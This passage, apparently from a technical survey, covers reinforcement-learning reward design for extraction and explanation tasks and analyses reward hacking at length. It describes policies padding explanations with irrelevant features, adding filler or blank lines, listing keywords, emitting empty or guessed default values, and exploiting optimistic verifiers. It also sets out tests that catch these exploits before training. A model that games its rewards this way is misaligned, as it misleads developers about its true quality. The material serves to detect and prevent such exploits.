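| GDPO (diffusion) | 63.19 | 64.23 | 76.25 | 77.29 |

The token weights added 1.0 to 4.5 points, and the probability estimate added 9.8 to 13.1. When the estimate was already in use, the weights added at most 1.9 points, and they slightly lowered the result for wd1. These figures are the best over several settings of each component, which gives the components an advantage over the base methods. The weights helped much more on Sudoku, where they raised wd1's accuracy on empty cells by 26 to 36 points.

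The progress score measures how decisive a step was, not whether its tokens were right. If a record has the wrong total, its correct vendor name still receives about 80–120% of the ordinary penalty. *TRUST-SQL* can distinguish a good proposal from a bad one because it has a separate reward for that part of the output. Token weights based on the policy's own predictions add no information about which parts are correct.

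### Varying the prompt within a group

None of these methods helps much when every output in a group gets the same scores. Adjali and colleagues try to prevent such groups in EAGER by changing the prompt. Each prompt contains a passage, the definition of the event type that occurs in it, and definitions of several other event types as distractors. In ordinary GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from one prompt with one set of distractors, and they tend to be alike.

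EAGER draws a new set of distractors for each output. For the sentence about hearing loss after azithromycin, one copy of the prompt might include a definition of a successful treatment, which is easy to confuse with an adverse event, while another includes only unrelated types. The passage and the correct answer stay the same, so the program can still compare the rewards. Adjali and colleagues report that this method produced far fewer groups with nearly identical rewards.

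Comparing outputs whose prompts contain different distractors also introduces noise. Suppose two outputs with confusing distractors score 0.5 and two with easy ones score 0.8. Their advantages are −1 and 1, even if the difference comes entirely from the prompts. Because the program draws the distractors before the policy writes anything, this noise should largely cancel out over many groups, but it makes each update less reliable.

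The benefit outweighed the noise on most datasets. With all six rewards, varying the distractors raised the F1 score on all seven datasets, by 8.3 points on average. With only the validity and extraction rewards, it raised the average F1 score on six datasets from 20.2 to 26.9 but lowered the score on M2E2, which has few events, from 43.46 to 30.22.

The experiment doesn't show that more varied rewards caused the gains. Drawing new distractors for every output also exposes the policy to many more combinations of event types, which could help it tell event types apart under any training method. A control that changed the distractors between groups but kept them fixed within each group, with the same total number of distractor sets, would separate the two explanations.

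## How models exploit a reward, and how to test one before training

A policy can learn to produce outputs that score well for the wrong reason, whether the developer uses one reward signal or combines several. This is hard to measure because the true quality of an output is usually unknown. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every output. They trained models on the correct reward and on faulty versions of it, and tested whether measuring the faults before training could predict the damage.

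### A task with a computable true reward

The task comes from access control, where a gate is a list of rules that allows or blocks a request from an AI agent based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the data contains credentials. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then extracts the features the explanation cites, producing a set much like the fields of a record.

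Each feature has only a few possible values, so a program can check all 124,416 possible requests. The program holds some features fixed and tries every combination of values for the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are sufficient to explain it. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

Let E be the set of cited features, U the set of all features that occur in any minimal reason, and M a single minimal reason. The exact reward is the F1 score of precision P and recall R, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision:

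$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_M \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Suppose a gate's only rule is to block requests that send credentials to a public website. For a blocked request, the minimal reason consists of those two features. Four explanations that all state the right decision would score:

| Features cited | Exact reward | Recall only | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and public website | 1 | 1 | 1 |
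| Credentials | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten features | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Arunkumar and colleagues tested seven kinds of faulty reward, each of which changes one part of the exact one:

- **Decision only** gives credit for stating the right decision and ignores the cited features.
- **Sufficiency** measures how far the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones.
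- **Recall only** measures how much of a minimal reason the explanation cites, again with no penalty for extras.
- **Noise** randomly switches each feature between cited and not cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- **Grouped features** treats related features, such as three flags about the data, as interchangeable.
- **Outdated rules** computes the correct reasons from a gate with one rule missing.
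- **Model judge** uses the language model Claude Haiku instead of a program to extract the cited features.

### Selection error

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues took 60 requests and used templates to write six kinds of explanation for them. One kind cited exactly the right features, one cited half of them, one cited everything and one cited only irrelevant features. Another gave the decision with no reasons, and the last stated the wrong decision. They then compared pairs of explanations that differed in true quality:

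$$\text{selection error} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The four explanations in the table form six pairs, and a tied pair counts as half an error. The decision-only reward ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5. Recall wrongly ranks the explanation with all ten features above the one that cites only credentials, and it ties the ten-feature explanation with the best one. Its selection error is therefore 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25. A sufficiency reward orders the four explanations the same way as recall.

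On the full test, the selection error was 0.504 for the decision-only reward, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.132 for recall. The three levels of noise gave errors of 0.043, 0.143 and 0.308. Grouping features or leaving out a rule gave errors below 0.05.

A reward can have a selection error of 0.5 because it ties every pair or because it ranks half of them backwards. Backwards rankings do more harm in training, so a developer should record them separately from ties. The decision-only reward mostly produces ties, because five of the six kinds of explanation state the right decision.

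The researchers also measured the average difference between each faulty reward and the true one. They call a reward optimistic if it scores outputs too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low.

### What happened in training

The main experiment used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, its explanations had an average true quality of 0.731 on 96 requests to gates that were absent from training. It was then trained for 150 steps with a simplified form of GRPO and eight outputs per group. The selection errors in the table come from a second set of test explanations, based on gates like those used in training. Paired figures for quality come from two runs.

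| Reward used in training | Selection error | True quality afterwards | Steps with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
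| Grouped features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The exact reward raised true quality to an average of 0.871. The first run with the sufficiency reward ended with a proxy score of 0.940, but true quality fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with features that the reward didn't penalise. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered, and got full marks from the sufficiency reward but 0.55 from the exact one.

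If the four explanations about credentials formed a GRPO group with the recall reward, their advantages would be 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. The update would reinforce citing every feature as strongly as citing the right two, and would discourage the short explanation that was half complete. Citing every feature is also safer for a policy that can't identify which ones matter.

Word counts did not reveal the padding. The padded explanations became slightly shorter, from about 65 words to 57 in the first run, because the model packed more features into each sentence. Counting the items in each output would have revealed the padding, as it would have revealed the redundant triples in Han and colleagues' explanation graphs.

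The decision-only reward failed because it saturated. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight outputs in a group usually scored the same, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The proxy score was 1.000, while true quality fell slightly below its starting point.

Noise causes dilution, in which the useful signal remains but is mixed with random errors. At a noise rate of 15%, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature switched. An explanation that cites exactly the two features that matter gains an average of 1.2 irrelevant ones, so it looks padded.

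Some faulty rewards did little or no harm. With outdated rules, the proxy reward ended at only 0.619 and 0.458, but true quality was about as high as with the exact reward. The proxy gave the explanations inaccurate scores but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends on the ranking.

The model judge had a low selection error, and training with it ended at 0.865, although it had looked risky because it scored the untrained model's explanations at 0.884, well above their true quality of 0.731. This result comes from one run with one judge, and the judge only had to list the cited features, which is easier than applying the broad rubrics that policies have exploited elsewhere. The judge scored the model's own explanations too high and the test explanations too low, so the direction of a reward's bias can depend on which outputs a developer checks.

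### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true quality reached with the exact reward minus the quality reached with the faulty one. They fitted a simple formula to 13 runs:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with an update}$$

The best value of β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives damage of 0.21 (1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547), close to the actual 0.204. For the decision-only reward, it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

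The final results of these 13 runs barely support the researchers' conclusion that optimistic rewards do more harm. Sufficiency and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about the same harm on average, 0.218 and 0.208. Their β values differ because the sufficiency runs did that harm in fewer updates.

A second implementation supports this more clearly. The team rewrote the training code for different hardware and trained Qwen and Phi-3.5-mini, a model of similar size, in several configurations. In the two Qwen runs closest to the original setup, sufficiency caused damage of 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% noise caused only 0.018 and 0.012. Recall caused damage of 0.122.

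Sufficiency again lowered true quality relative to the exact reward in all ten new comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The drop was much smaller, however, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. Changing the number of trainable parameters or their numerical precision didn't explain the gap, nor did compressing the model. The formula's values of β also fell, to 0.565 and 0.175. Developers can therefore use selection error to help choose between rewards, but not to predict how many points a run will lose.

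All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, because an 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the hardware. More capable models may exploit the reward more. With longer supervised fine-tuning, the damage to Phi rose from 0.017 to 0.087, but both figures are uncertain enough that the increase could be due to chance.

A test on real access rules shows that even F1 can fail to penalise padding. The padded model cited almost every feature and still had the highest F1 score of the six models tested, at 0.779, though the differences were within the margin of error. F1 penalises padding strongly only when there are many irrelevant features to cite, and two of the five sets of rules had only three features in total. If two of three features matter, citing all three gives an F1 score of 0.8, whereas citing all ten in the earlier example gives 0.33.

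### Filler, long lists and keywords

A model rewarded for length can pad its output in any way the reward doesn't penalize. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts, and one of the rewards was for reasoning of 150 to 400 tokens. Some models reached that length by adding blank lines or repeating the same step, which could cause training to collapse. The researchers added half credit from 100 tokens, so that the model could lengthen its reasoning gradually, and gave no credit to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row. The limit on line breaks doesn't stop a model from repeating a sentence.

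In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model learned to list many emotion words because each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The paper multiplies the reward by a penalty if the output is longer than the reference. For an output of six words and a reference of three, its three versions of the penalty are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. Under the mildest, the longer output would still earn more if the extra words doubled the original reward.

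Adding another check can create a new exploit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One version of the reward gave credit for naming things in the image from a prepared list, which had 19 entries on average. By the published formula, naming one entry adds 0.17 and naming all 19 adds 0.75, whether or not the entries help answer the question.

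A large model classified outputs as reward hacking if, for example, they refused needlessly or ignored the question. For the smallest policy, the keyword check raised the share of such outputs from 25.5% to 27.7%. The increase is only about seven of 320 test outputs, but the share also rose for the three larger policies.

When a model judge checked the visual evidence instead, the share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the second result comes from questions about charts, so the task changed as well as the check. The researchers also used the same model as the judge in training and to detect hacking, which may have biased the result in the judge's favour.

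### Empty, default and copied values

In JSON extraction, the simplest exploits would be to leave a field empty, fill it with a common value, or copy the wrong value from the source. Published cases are scarce, but the formulas of some recent rewards show how the first two could earn reward.

*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, describes testing every reward term on constructed answers before training. An empty answer had earned a quarter of the total score. Such scores occur partly because an empty list has no items out of place, so it passes any check on their order.

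The table reward in *Chart-RVR* gives 0.5 for JSON that parses and another 0.5 if it contains the keys `columns` and `rows`. Correct headers and cells are worth up to 2 more. Sinha and colleagues included the credit for keys to help the model get started, and don't report that any model exploited it. Once every output in a group has the keys, they all get the same credit, so it has no effect in GRPO.

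The risk comes earlier, when long tables often fail to parse. An empty table with both keys always earns 1. A serious attempt that gets 60% of the headers and cells right earns 2.2 if it parses and nothing if it doesn't, so it earns less on average than the empty table if it parses less than 45% of the time.

The table reward rose during training, but the trained model's table errors on the test charts were higher than the untrained model's on four of five datasets. On PlotQA, for example, the error rose from 0.65 to 1.03. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 1.13, so the training tables are a more likely cause than an exploit. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, also reports that the trained model's reasoning contained fewer numbers with no match in the reference table.

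A model can gain reward by filling in default values if a wrong guess never scores lower than a blank. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that checks JSON validity, then scores each field by how few characters must change to match the reference. A missing field scores zero. Suppose the date on a receipt is 2026-03-02 but is too blurred to read. The guess 2026-03-15 matches eight of ten characters and scores 0.8, while a null scores zero. The policy would learn to fill in a plausible date whenever it can't read the real one.

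A penalty for wrong values can discourage guessing. If a correct value scores 1, a null scores 0 and a wrong value scores −c, guessing has a higher expected reward than returning null only when the probability of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. The right c depends on how much harm a wrong value does.

*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) applies a similar idea to extracting signs of an attack, such as suspicious addresses, from malicious scripts. If everything the model extracts is wrong, the precision score becomes negative, as low as −0.45. The penalty is larger if the script contained nothing to extract, because the model then invented an answer rather than missing the right one.

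A rule that a value must occur in the source would accept a receipt's tax in place of its total, so copied values need a different check. A developer can test for this flaw by putting the tax in the `total` field and seeing whether the reward falls.

### A test to run before training

The method of Arunkumar and colleagues also works without an exact program, if people can agree which of two outputs is better. It needs no training run:

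1. Choose a few dozen prompts that cover the main kinds of input, including some with nothing to extract. Write an output for each that is known to be good.
2. Write variants with known faults, such as a wrong value, a reversed relation, a missing item, a repeated item, an empty record, a default value and a value copied from the wrong place. Also write good outputs that differ from the reference in wording.
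3. Have people decide which output in each pair is better before anyone sees the scores. Leave out pairs that they consider equally good.
4. Score every output with the complete reward program, including the part that extracts the answer.
5. Count wrong orders and ties, both overall and for each fault, and compute the selection error.

The fourth step matters because extraction can fail even when the scoring is correct. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation in which a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before reaching the answer. The grading program then took an intermediate number from the reasoning and marked it wrong. After the team fixed this, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, so the program had caused much of the apparent failure. The test outputs should therefore include some that stop early and some that contain several candidate answers.

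Counting by fault shows where to repair the reward. Reward error sensitivity, which Nair and colleagues proposed for SQL, also handles one error at a time, but it compares average rewards instead of the order of pairs.

In the smoking example, the reference is (smoking; causes; cancer), and the four test outputs are an exact copy, the reversed triple A, the paraphrase B and the repeated triple C. The copy is better than the other three, and both B and C are better than A. Whether B is better than C depends on the use, so we leave that pair out and keep the other five.

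The table compares four rewards. Similarity recall uses the same illustrative scores as before, 0.95 for A and 0.87 for B. The reward in the last column compares labels by similarity but requires the relation to run in the right direction.

| Output | Exact recall | Similarity recall | Exact F1 | Similarity F1 with direction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: correct triple twice | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
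| B: cigarettes, tumours | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.64 |
| A: reversed | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ties | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Selection error** | **0.2** | **0.3** | **0.1** | **0** |

Exact recall doesn't penalize the repetition in C. The reference has one triple and the output contains it, so the score is 1 whether the model writes it once or ten times. Exact recall also gives A and B the same score. Similarity recall gives them different scores but ranks them in the wrong order. The last reward ranks all five pairs correctly, but five pairs from one sentence are far too few to approve it.

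A tie between a clean output and a padded one can still lead to padding. Suppose the policy is only 60% sure which way the relation runs. If it writes one triple, its average exact recall is at most 0.6, but if it writes both directions, its recall is always 1. Even exact F1 gives the contradictory pair 0.67, slightly more than the average of 0.6 for a single guess. A rule that rejects contradictory triples would remove this advantage. For each tie, it is worth checking whether padding would help a policy that is unsure of the answer.

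### Checking the policy as well

Testing a reward on sample outputs shows which faulty outputs it would accept, but a policy can exploit only the faults it produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied flaws in model judges and found that which flaw a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. A measure combining the two identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where one occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six of them.

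For example, a judge might accept 90% of outputs with an invented source and 40% of those with a repeated fact. If the policy invents a source in one output in 1,000 but repeats a fact in one in 20, the judge will accept about 22 times as many outputs with repeated facts as with invented sources, so repetition is the more urgent problem. The rarer fault may still become dominant later if the policy keeps producing it, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also warns.

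Before training, a developer can estimate these rates by sampling perhaps eight outputs for each of 100 training prompts. The same sample shows how many groups would have identical rewards, and it can reveal that an exploit is already common. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the answers that the checking program accepted were wrong before GRPO began. After each run had sampled 320 responses, that share averaged 97.8%. The acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

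New faults can appear during training, so some checks need to continue. Yao and colleagues suggest looking at the outputs that score higher than the starting model's output for the same prompt. If failures are more common among these than among all outputs, the reward is favouring failures.

A bad training run doesn't prove that the reward is bad. An early version of Arunkumar and colleagues' training code didn't limit the size of updates, and one run with the exact reward collapsed to a true quality of 0.401. Another GRPO program ran without an error but left the model unchanged. Running the same code on a small task with a trusted reward can catch both problems.
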